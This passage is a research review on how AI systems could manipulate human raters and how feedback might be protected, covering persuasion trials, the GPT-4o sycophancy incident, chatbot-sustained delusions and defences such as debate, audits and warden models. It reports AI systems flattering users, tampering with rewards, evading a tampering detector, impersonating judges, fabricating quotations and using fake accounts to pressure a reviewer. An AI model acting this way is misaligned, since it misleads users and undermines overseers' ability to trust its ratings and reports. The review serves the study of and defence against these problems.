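Knowing more about a person seems to make political messages only slightly more persuasive. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation increased the effect by only 0.43 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, similarly found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Anonymity may therefore protect annotators less than the experiments with simulated users suggested, at least against arguments that work on people in general.

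Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right, annotators who hold conversations with the model they are rating are more vulnerable to persuasion than those who read single answers.

### From a changed belief to a reward

Most participants in these trials were students or online workers with no training in checking an AI system's claims. They used a system for minutes rather than months, and researchers had usually told it which side to argue. In ordinary training, a model would have to learn without such instructions that changing a rater's beliefs can earn approval. None of the trials trained a model on participants' approval to see whether it would learn this.

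The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to rater manipulation, because it used measured changes in people's opinions to make models more persuasive. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move someone. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

For two open Llama models, this raised the average change in opinion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points. Training the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate but didn't detectably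 increase persuasion, so the training method matters as well as what the data are selected for.

The reward model selected the chatbot's replies but was never used to update the chatbot. It was trained on measurements of how far people's opinions moved, which developers don't normally collect. Approval is a less direct measure of belief, because a rater may approve an answer without being persuaded by it, or be persuaded and still mark it down for being too long.

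## What deployed systems have shown

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' approval, then withdrew it within days because it flattered them. Unlike the persuasion trials, this case involved ratings that changed a deployed product. But like the other evidence from deployed systems, it shows only part of the process by which a model could influence a rater and be rewarded for it.

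### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it called the new replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it added that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

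During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer in several ways, including whether it is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The weights on these scores shape the finished model. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

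Two changes that are harmless separately can together make training favour flattery, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new signal from user feedback scores them 0.3 and 0.7. If user feedback counts for 30% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.63, so training still favours frankness. Now suppose the model can also use its memory of users to flatter them more precisely, which raises the user-feedback score for flattery to 0.9. The flattering answer then scores 0.69, so training favours it. Neither the new signal nor memory would have been enough alone. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

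OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The model generally did well on standard evaluations of its behaviour, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the new version because the evaluation and trial results were favourable, and later said this was the wrong decision.

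The live trial was a weak check because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If users rate flattery highly during training, they will probably rate it highly in the trial too.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception or hallucination block a launch, even when user ratings looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, try some updates on volunteers first, and revise its use of feedback to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This last change could help with impulsive advice, which people may later regret, much as the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment lowered their ratings once they learned what they had bought. It would help less with false claims that users never check.

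In this episode, a reward based partly on users' reactions seems to have helped make a widely used model more sycophantic, as the experiments on optimising simulated user feedback had suggested it could. But neither post-mortem reports a test that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

The evidence about beliefs is much weaker. OpenAI described sycophancy, the easiest of the four degrees of influence, rather than the creation of new false beliefs. Validation may have made some users more confident in beliefs they already held, but OpenAI didn't report measuring that. It also gave no evidence that the model had led users to believe something false and then earned approval for repeating it.

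### Delusions in long conversations

Long conversations make it easier to study whether a chatbot's agreement strengthens a false belief. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Ten had mostly used GPT-4o, one had used GPT-5, and the model was unknown for the other eight. Many came to believe that their chatbot was sentient or that they had made it so. Many also believed pseudoscientific theories, often with mystical themes.

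In such conversations, the user may drive the delusion while the chatbot only echoes it, just as television and radio have shaped what some people's delusions were about without necessarily causing them. Or the user and the chatbot may reinforce each other. To compare these possibilities, Mehta and colleagues used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. The model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing one.

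They then modelled how earlier messages affected later ones. For a user's message, the formula is roughly:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + β₁ × recent influence from the chatbot + β₂ × recent influence from the user

Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each delusional message adds to the recent influence, which then decays at a constant rate each turn. The β values set how strongly that influence affects the next message. A matching formula covers the chatbot's messages, giving four pathways in all.

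The one-way version of the model, which left out the chatbot's influence on the user, fitted the data much worse. The standard statistic for comparing two such models was 2,988, but it would average about 3 if the chatbot had no influence on the user.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Turns until half the influence has gone | Average contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
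| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to the chatbot's own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost immediately. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and it exceeded the user's effect after about two turns. The chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier messages contributed the most on average. For about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its earlier ones had raised the odds of another delusional message more than sevenfold.

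This differs from simple flattery, because a chatbot that only echoed its user would drop a delusion soon after the user stopped mentioning it. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after making a harmful statement, as well as whether they avoid making one. Their finding also means that a chatbot could keep returning to a false claim within a conversation without any new reward.

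The study can't show how common any of this is. Many participants came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, and others came through contacts in the media. All 19 had experienced relatively severe delusions and chose to donate their logs to a study of chatbot harms.

The study also wasn't an experiment, since deliberately provoking delusions would be unethical. A chatbot's message may help predict what the user writes next because something else affects both. For example, if someone sleeps badly for several nights and becomes more absorbed in a theory, both sides of the conversation may become more delusional even if the chatbot isn't influencing the user.

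The language model's labels add some uncertainty. Judged by the most common verdict of three human raters, about a quarter of the chatbot messages and about a third of the user messages it labelled delusional were not. The model also read each message together with the three before it, so a delusional chatbot message could have made the user's next message look delusional too. That would exaggerate the chatbot's apparent influence.

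The logs provide evidence that a system's outputs can help sustain false beliefs, although they don't show how firmly people believed what they wrote. They are also closer to everyday use than the persuasion trials. But the study didn't examine whether these users gave better ratings to replies that fitted their delusions, or whether any developer trained a model on those ratings.

### When people and models learn from each other

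A false belief could also spread through training. A model learns what many people think, repeats it to them, and then learns from their responses. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) call it lock-in when a belief becomes dominant and hard to dislodge.

In one mathematical model, an AI system and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the concentration of lead in a town's water. Everyone takes repeated measurements with random errors. People combine their own measurements with what the system reports, and the system combines its evidence with what it learns from them. People mistakenly treat the system's report as independent evidence, even though it already includes their views. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the system learns from the resulting estimates.

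Confidence at each step works like this:

a person's confidence = confidence from their own measurements + λ₂ × the system's confidence

the system's confidence = confidence from its own measurements + λ₁ × the total confidence of all the people

Here λ₂ is how much people trust the system, and λ₁ is how much weight the system gives each person, which represents how strongly training makes it learn from human preferences. When a piece of evidence travels from the people to the system and back, its weight changes by a factor of

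number of people × λ₁ × λ₂.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if this factor is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the probability of converging on the truth is zero, and everyone grows more and more confident in a wrong value. Simulations with factors of 0.9 and 1.1 matched this prediction.

With 100 people, small differences in trust have a large effect. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.09, the factor is 0.81, and after ten trips round the loop a measurement has about 12% of its original weight. If both are 0.11, the factor is 1.21, and the same measurement has nearly seven times its original weight. New measurements keep arriving, but the recycled evidence grows faster, so the earliest measurements continue to dominate.

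The result sounds more alarming than it is, because it counts any final value other than the exact truth as false. If 100 people start with independent errors, most of the errors will cancel out and the group may settle very close to the right answer. The danger is greater when people start with the same error. If most of the town has read the same mistaken report about its water, the loop will make them more certain of it, and later tests will do little to change their minds.

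Real systems also differ from the model. A larger group doesn't automatically cross the threshold, since people may give less weight to each member's opinion as the group grows. Fact-checking can also counteract the loop, as can abilities that an AI system gains without learning from people. Qiu and colleagues leave open the net effect of these factors.

In this model, the system has no incentive, including approval, to mislead anyone, so a shared false belief can arise without manipulation. RLHF might then reward claims that fit the belief, whatever the belief's source.

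Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions on a controversial topic. These agents consulted a supposed expert, another copy of the model that had learned its views from theirs. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. The topics were mostly matters of opinion, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations, and the agents received no new evidence, so the simulation did not test whether facts would have stopped their views from converging.

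### A drop in diversity after new versions

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in real use by analyzing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models over about a year, through a website that offered access to them. They extracted millions of concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

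If models absorb people's views and feed them back, a new version trained on newer human data might make users' messages less varied. Qiu and colleagues therefore checked whether the trend in message diversity changed direction when the website switched to a new version. Most other influences change gradually, so an abrupt change in the trend on that date would be some evidence that the switch caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test.

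Other results were less consistent. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The researchers also examined the most active 1% of users, controlling for user, date, language and other factors. All six versions of this analysis suggested that new model versions reduced diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

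Even if new versions caused the drops, the loop may not be the reason. A new version might refuse more questions or give answers that invite a narrower range of follow-ups, for reasons unrelated to its human training data. People may also have changed what they used each model for. Qiu and colleagues consider rival companies' launches an unlikely explanation, because those didn't coincide with the switches, but say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred. They suggest that AI companies could find out by running randomised experiments on their own chatbots. Outside researchers could do something similar with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

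The WildChat analysis found a change in the range of topics people wrote about, which doesn't show that they came to believe anything false. People's messages can become less varied because more of them have learned the truth or because they have started using a chatbot mainly for work. The analysis didn't measure whether users' beliefs were accurate or whether users rewarded answers that matched those beliefs. It also assumed that WildChat users resembled the people whose data trained the next version, and didn't trace whether anyone's messages were used in training.

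### Raters who use AI

A rater who asks an AI system which answer is better lets that system influence the rating immediately, whereas training data can affect raters only after a developer releases a new model. If the system consulted is the one being rated, or an earlier version of it, it helps judge its own work.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some people who train OpenAI's models use AI to do the job. Hundreds of OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly to check that the replies aren't too sycophantic. An internal document forbids contractors to use AI, and the ban extends to the writing aid Grammarly and AI translation for those who review other contractors' work. Companies have caught and dismissed people for using AI. One contractor told Cox that they saw AI use "all the time", but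 Cox gives no measured rate.

To detect raters' use of AI, reviewers look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Most of these signs appear only in written comments. A rater who asks a chatbot whether answer A or B is better, waits a while and then clicks B leaves little for a reviewer to notice.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) provides the best measurement of how often online workers use AI on their tasks, though it covers research participants, not people who rate answers for AI companies. Workers who used ChatGPT every week donated their chat histories, which the study matched with records of 712,930 submissions to an online research platform. About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it. That share had not detectably risen in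 more than three years, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

Half of those submissions involved questions with a limited range of answers, which makes them more like ratings than essays. The platform's AI detector doesn't cover such questions. Workers were almost always paid for assisted submissions, even when the instructions prohibited AI. The true rate could be higher than 1% because the study counted only ChatGPT use, or lower because it followed only people who used ChatGPT every week.

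Surveys give much larger numbers, partly because they measure something else. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers had noticed AI use. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. The paper also cites earlier estimates that 30–40% of online workers use language models to write text. A worker who used AI once in a hundred tasks would count towards the 30–40% but add little to Guntuku's 1%. Picking the better of two answers also takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so raters may have less reason to use AI, except when they need to check a difficult fact.

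The effect of raters letting an assistant choose for them depends on how many comparisons it decides. Suppose the false answer about the town's water wins 55% of comparisons without the assistant, and the assistant always picks that answer. If the assistant decides 1% of comparisons, the false answer wins about 55.5%. If it decides 30%, the false answer wins 68.5%, about as large an increase as the one calculated earlier from the conspiracy conversations. Even if the assistant decides few comparisons overall, it could decide many more on a specialised subject where a few heavy users do most of the rating.

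Another contractor admitted to Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random. An assistant shared by many raters would do more damage than random answers, because its errors wouldn't cancel out. A bored rater can copy its verdict without forming an opinion, and a false claim would then earn approval without changing what the rater believes.

These sources show that some people in rating jobs use AI, and that people doing similar online work occasionally do too. They don't show which systems the raters consulted, how often the AI's advice was wrong, or whether it changed the ratings enough to affect a trained model.

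The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model it tested in July had used fake accounts, which seemed to belong to independent people, to pressure a human reviewer (AISI, 2026). The test involved no training feedback, so it shows a model trying to sway someone's judgement but not being rewarded for it.

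## Tests of ways to protect feedback

Developers can try to stop raters' false beliefs from turning into rewards by checking ratings against better evidence, collecting them in ways that are harder to influence, showing raters opposing arguments or warnings, or no longer relying on human raters. Some other defences have known problems. Correcting for raters' beliefs requires knowing those beliefs. Filters and extra safety training did not stop Williams and colleagues' chatbots from manipulating users in subtler ways, and a probe failed to identify the incorrect programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

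Most tests of the remaining defences cover influence within a single answer or conversation. None involved a system that had spent months shaping what its raters believed, so the arguments for or against each defence in that situation are based on how the defence works rather than on test results.

### Audits against gold labels

An audit compares a sample of raters' verdicts with gold labels. If the audit shows that raters approved a false answer, the developer can correct the score before training on it, so that the system isn't rewarded for that approval.

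The most useful number to track is the false-approval rate. Suppose raters accept 10% of a model's wrong outputs before training, and the developer wants to know whether this rises to 20% afterwards. The audit needs roughly this many wrong outputs from each version of the model:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. In this case n is about 200. Detecting a rise as large as the one Wen and colleagues found with their task-specific reward, from 41% to 65%, would take about 65 wrong outputs, but detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800.

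Auditors don't know in advance which outputs are wrong. If a model is wrong one time in ten, they have to establish the right answer to about 2,000 questions to find 200 wrong outputs, so audits take more work as models improve. Audits can also miss manipulation of a small group. If the false-approval rate doubles from 10% to 20% among 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else, the overall rate rises only to 10.2%. Detecting that rise would take more than 350,000 wrong outputs, unless the auditors knew which users to sample separately.

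Majority votes among human raters also rely on raters making independent errors, and a shared false belief can make the majority less accurate than a single rater. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. If a shared false belief cuts each rater's accuracy to 30% on a particular question, the majority of five raters is right only 16% of the time and the majority of 25 only 2%, so adding raters makes the wrong verdict more likely and also makes it look more certain.

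Panels of AI judges have a similar weakness. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models that judge whether answers are correct, gives the variance of a panel's error as

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With independent errors, five judges cut the variance by 80%. With a correlation of 0.5, they cut it by only 40%, and no number of judges could cut it by more than half. The best three-judge panel in the study was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes.

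Auditors therefore need evidence that the system hasn't influenced. For the town's water, that means the laboratory's original results or a fresh sample from the tap. Reading ten more articles wouldn't help if they all repeated the same chatbot's summary.

AI auditors could learn to discount such repetition. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on invented reports that stated where each piece of information came from. The training penalised a model for changing its confidence when a new report only repeated an old one. After eight repetitions, models trained without this penalty had shifted their confidence by about 1 in log-odds, enough to move it from 50% to 73%. With the penalty, the shift was about 0.1, enough to move it from 50% to 52%. But the researchers told the models where every report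 came from, and left open the separate problem of tracing a claim on the web to its origin.

### Approval of actions the system didn't take

Ordinary training scores the action a system has just taken, so an action that distorts feedback can raise its own score. Decoupled approval is meant to prevent this. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the system draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other. Training then uses that score to adjust only the action the system asked about.

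An example with invented numbers shows why decoupled approval helps. Suppose a frank reply deserves a score of 0.5 and a flattering one deserves 0.3, but flattery puts raters in a good mood, which adds 0.4 to whatever they score next. In ordinary training, the flattering reply scores 0.7 and the frank one 0.5. With decoupled approval, the rater reads one reply and scores another. If a fraction p of the system's replies are flattering, good moods raise the scores of both kinds of reply by 0.4p on average, so the frank reply keeps its lead of 0.2.

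Uesato and colleagues proved that this works for any distortion that adds the same amount to the supervisor's score for every action. They tested it in the apple-collecting world where Kumar and colleagues stored rewards in movable blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
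| Approval of the action taken, one step at a time | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the learner couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Even the learner with secure rewards disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so that figure probably reflects accidents. Most of the improvement came from having the learner consider one step at a time, and decoupling accounted for the rest. In a second pair of learners, which used Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

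The detector caught every episode with tampering when the learner wasn't trained against it. But a learner that lost reward whenever the detector fired began moving each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest that developers could also use a detector to decide whether to release a system, though this fails if the system has already learned to evade the detector.

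Belief shaping can violate the assumption behind the proof. Uesato and colleagues warn about "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise their own scores in particular. A rater who hears that the town's water was fine, for example, becomes more likely to approve that claim. Suppose the true answer deserves a score of 0.5 and the false one 0.3, and hearing the false answer adds 0.4 to the false answer's score only. If the system gives the false answer in a share p of cases, that answer scores 0.3 + 0.4p on average, which exceeds 0.5 once p is above one half. Decoupled approval would then reinforce the false answer, though it would suppress it at lower values of p.

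The method also assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate before any tampering. In the experiments, a neural network trained on the true rewards supplied that approval. Real raters may already hold false beliefs, including some picked up from earlier versions of the system. They would also have to judge actions whose results they never see.

### Rating after the outcome

Hindsight feedback lets people see how things turned out before they rate, which makes a false belief less likely to earn the AI approval. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, customers regretted far fewer purchases when the assistant had been trained on such ratings.

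The theory behind it separates two ways of valuing a conversation. Foresight value is the benefit a person expects, given what they believe after talking to the assistant. Hindsight value is the benefit predicted by a separate model of the world. Suppose a television is worth 1 to a shopper if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant has made the shopper 90% sure that it does, the foresight value is 0.8. If the separate model puts the chance at 10%, the hindsight value is −0.8.

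Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. One language model predicts what a customer would do and how the purchase would turn out, and the rater sees this outcome before giving feedback. The simulator can be a copy of the assistant, as long as the conversation doesn't influence its predictions about the product. The simulator may still make mistakes, but the assistant can't gain by persuading it to make them.

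Hindsight training that used only shopping conversations also improved a Llama 3 model's average score on a published set of tests for hallucination, where models state false information as fact. The score rose from 0.44 to 0.50. Ordinary RLHF, also using only shopping conversations, lowered it slightly, to 0.43.

Hindsight can't correct a false belief if people never see an outcome that shows it was wrong. For example, someone who drinks water with slightly too much lead may never notice an effect. Participants in the human experiment who bought nothing also received no further information, so an assistant that talked people out of a good purchase would go uncorrected, much like Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot.

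Simulated outcomes give an AI system another way to shape what raters believe. If the simulator learned from false reports that the town's water was fine, it may predict good health for everyone who drinks it, and the rater, judging the answer by that false outcome, will then approve a false answer.

### Debate before human judges

Debate gives raters evidence that a single system might leave out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in short turns while a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, if one debater shows the nine clean lead tests, the other can win by producing the missing three. The proposal relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

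Part of the argument comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads a single answer can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. In an early experiment, the judge was a simple program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time without debate and 88.9% of the time when two agents competed to convince it.

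Two studies tested how much people's existing beliefs matter in a debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with strong views about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical. Participants judged factual claims before and after talking either to two AI advisers on opposite sides or to one that argued for a randomly chosen side. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the single adviser argued against a correct judgement, participants abandoned that judgement about half the time.

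Sceptical participants also became more accurate after debate. However, debate's advantage over a single adviser was only 4.7 percentage points for them, compared with 15.2 points for mainstream participants, and the smaller advantage could be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing raters whose background beliefs a system has shaped. Its experiments involved 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. About half the participants began with a false general belief. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is likely to misjudge a more specific question about American policy towards them in the 1970s.

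Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. Majority votes among people who had read the same debate were right 62.5% of the time, but letting judges discuss the question did not improve accuracy. Judges who ended up at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. A developer could give these judges' verdicts more weight, though judges may also be confident in a false belief because they have heard it many times.

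In training, debate rewards the false side of any question on which the true side wins less than half the time. An average accuracy of 58% doesn't rule this out for questions where nearly every rater starts with the same false belief.

Style can also influence the result of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, professional jargon, logical fallacies or an appeal to first impressions. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong.

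That estimate may be too high for ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, and the opponent's speeches had not changed in response to the trick. A trained opponent might point out the trick or use it too.

### Training with an AI critic

The studies with human judges measured how people respond to debates but did not use their verdicts to train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on difficult maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge instead of a person. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, whose reward was the share of unfavourable verdicts.

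Without the critic, approval kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed near its peak. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

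The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge mistook for quality. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution, although this did less harm when the solver could reply. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead to such exploitation unless designers restrict the debaters. They also rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, but it improved only slowly.

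*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for debate to succeed on programming and logic problems. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Debate helped significantly in the three of five model pairings that met these conditions. A single critique provided most of the benefit, so a developer may not need a full debate.

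AI advisers can also try to settle their differences together. In tests with AI judges, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that this helped the weakest judge by 6.3% compared with debate, but did slightly worse than debate for stronger judges. The method would be riskier where both advisers share a false belief, since they would have no disagreement to resolve. Debate has a similar problem, because the debater arguing for the true answer may have no evidence to offer if both debaters learned about the town's water from the same news summaries.

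Showing raters an AI system's verdict is a simpler kind of help, but it can pass on the system's mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI's verdict and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters on examples where the AI was wrong. This didn't happen when raters saw evidence without a verdict, search results alone, or a debate between two verdicts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people a model's two most likely answers helped when the model was right, but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong.

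The results were better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of people checking a type of court judgment with help from an AI assistant. The reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. That balance could change if training rewarded the assistant for errors that people miss.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to make a system safe. The system must have become good at debating, and good debating must mean that it is mostly honest. It must also stay about as honest once people are using it, and they must be using it in a setting that can tolerate some errors. A false belief shared by the judges undermines the link between good debating and honesty, because the best way to win may then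 be to agree with the judges.

### Warnings from a third party

Another model can watch a conversation and warn the person about manipulation before it changes their mind. This defence acts at the point where a system's outputs shape the rater's beliefs. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested such a "warden" with 120 people. The warden could send the user a private note after each of the other model's messages, but it couldn't block or rewrite anything.

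Each participant made four decisions after talking to an AI model: whom to hire, which files to share, which business plan to present and which fund to invest in. In two of the conversations, chosen at random, the model had a hidden aim, such as steering the participant towards a fund that paid it high fees. The warden was an older, weaker model than the one it watched.

The manipulative model got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Its success rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points for files, business plans and investments. For hiring it fell by only 19 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

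The warden also raised false alarms. When the model was honest, its advice led to the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden present. If rejecting good advice is as harmful as accepting bad advice, then at these rates the warden does more good than harm only when at least 20% of conversations are manipulative. A developer who expects manipulation to be much rarer would need a more accurate warden, or would have to limit this one to settings where mistakes are especially harmful.

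In simulations of 14 kinds of decision, wardens cut manipulators' success from 34.7% to 12.3%. A warden as capable as the manipulator reduced it to 10.8%. One no more capable than the simulated user still reduced it to 13.5%, which suggests that a warden can help people resist a system more capable than itself. In another set of simulations, manipulators succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only announce a risk.

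Using wardens in training would mean giving them to annotators or users while they rate answers, which Wachowiak and colleagues didn't test. Their wardens looked for signs such as false urgency, guilt and escalating pressure. A calm statement that the town's water was fine has none of these signs, especially if it agrees with everything the rater has read. The warden has access only to the current conversation, so it can't detect that an earlier one planted the belief. The manipulator also couldn't learn from the warden's warnings. Training against a warden could teach a model to evade it, as Uesato and colleagues' learner evaded the tampering detector.

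### Automatic checks and AI judges

If a program checks answers in place of human raters, the reward no longer depends on what raters believe, so an AI system can't raise it by manipulating them. This only works for answers that a program can check. Developers don't seem to have published what share of training now uses automatic checks, AI judges or people. Kenton and colleagues think AI judges could become the main source of reward for tasks without a known answer. Their examples are summarizing long documents, doing open-ended research and weighing trade-offs between values.

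An incomplete check can still reward a wrong output, as Wen and colleagues' two easy tests did. Checks of a final answer can also reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. For questions of fact, someone has to write the answer key. If they rely on a false news report that the town's water was fine, the program will mark the true answer wrong every time, more consistently than human raters would.

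AI judges can apply the same standard to far more answers than people can, but human errors can still enter their feedback. Judges learn from text that people wrote and sometimes from people's ratings, and developers write their instructions. Hofstätter and colleagues' judge, for example, passed on its false beliefs about fruit to the models it rated.

Debate doesn't reliably correct a judge that holds false beliefs. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges false general beliefs through their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before a debate to 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A judge that had picked up a false belief in training might respond differently from one given the belief through instructions.

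Larger panels of AI judges didn't help either. When three copies of one model discussed a question, a judge in the minority abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. With different models on the panel, those rates were 18.7% and 25.8%, though with only three judges this reversal could be due to chance. Mixing models from different developers may therefore reduce some errors, but it can't remove a false claim that they all learned from the same sources.

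Freezing an AI judge, like freezing a reward model, keeps the model in training from changing it between answers. The model can still persuade the judge within a single answer, as Kenton and colleagues' solver did. The protection is weaker across generations of models. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use one generation as the judge for the next. If the first generation fills the web with reports that the town's water was fine, a judge trained on that text may accept them as true. A judge trained before those reports appeared would avoid the error, but it would have no information about last summer's lead tests without outside evidence.
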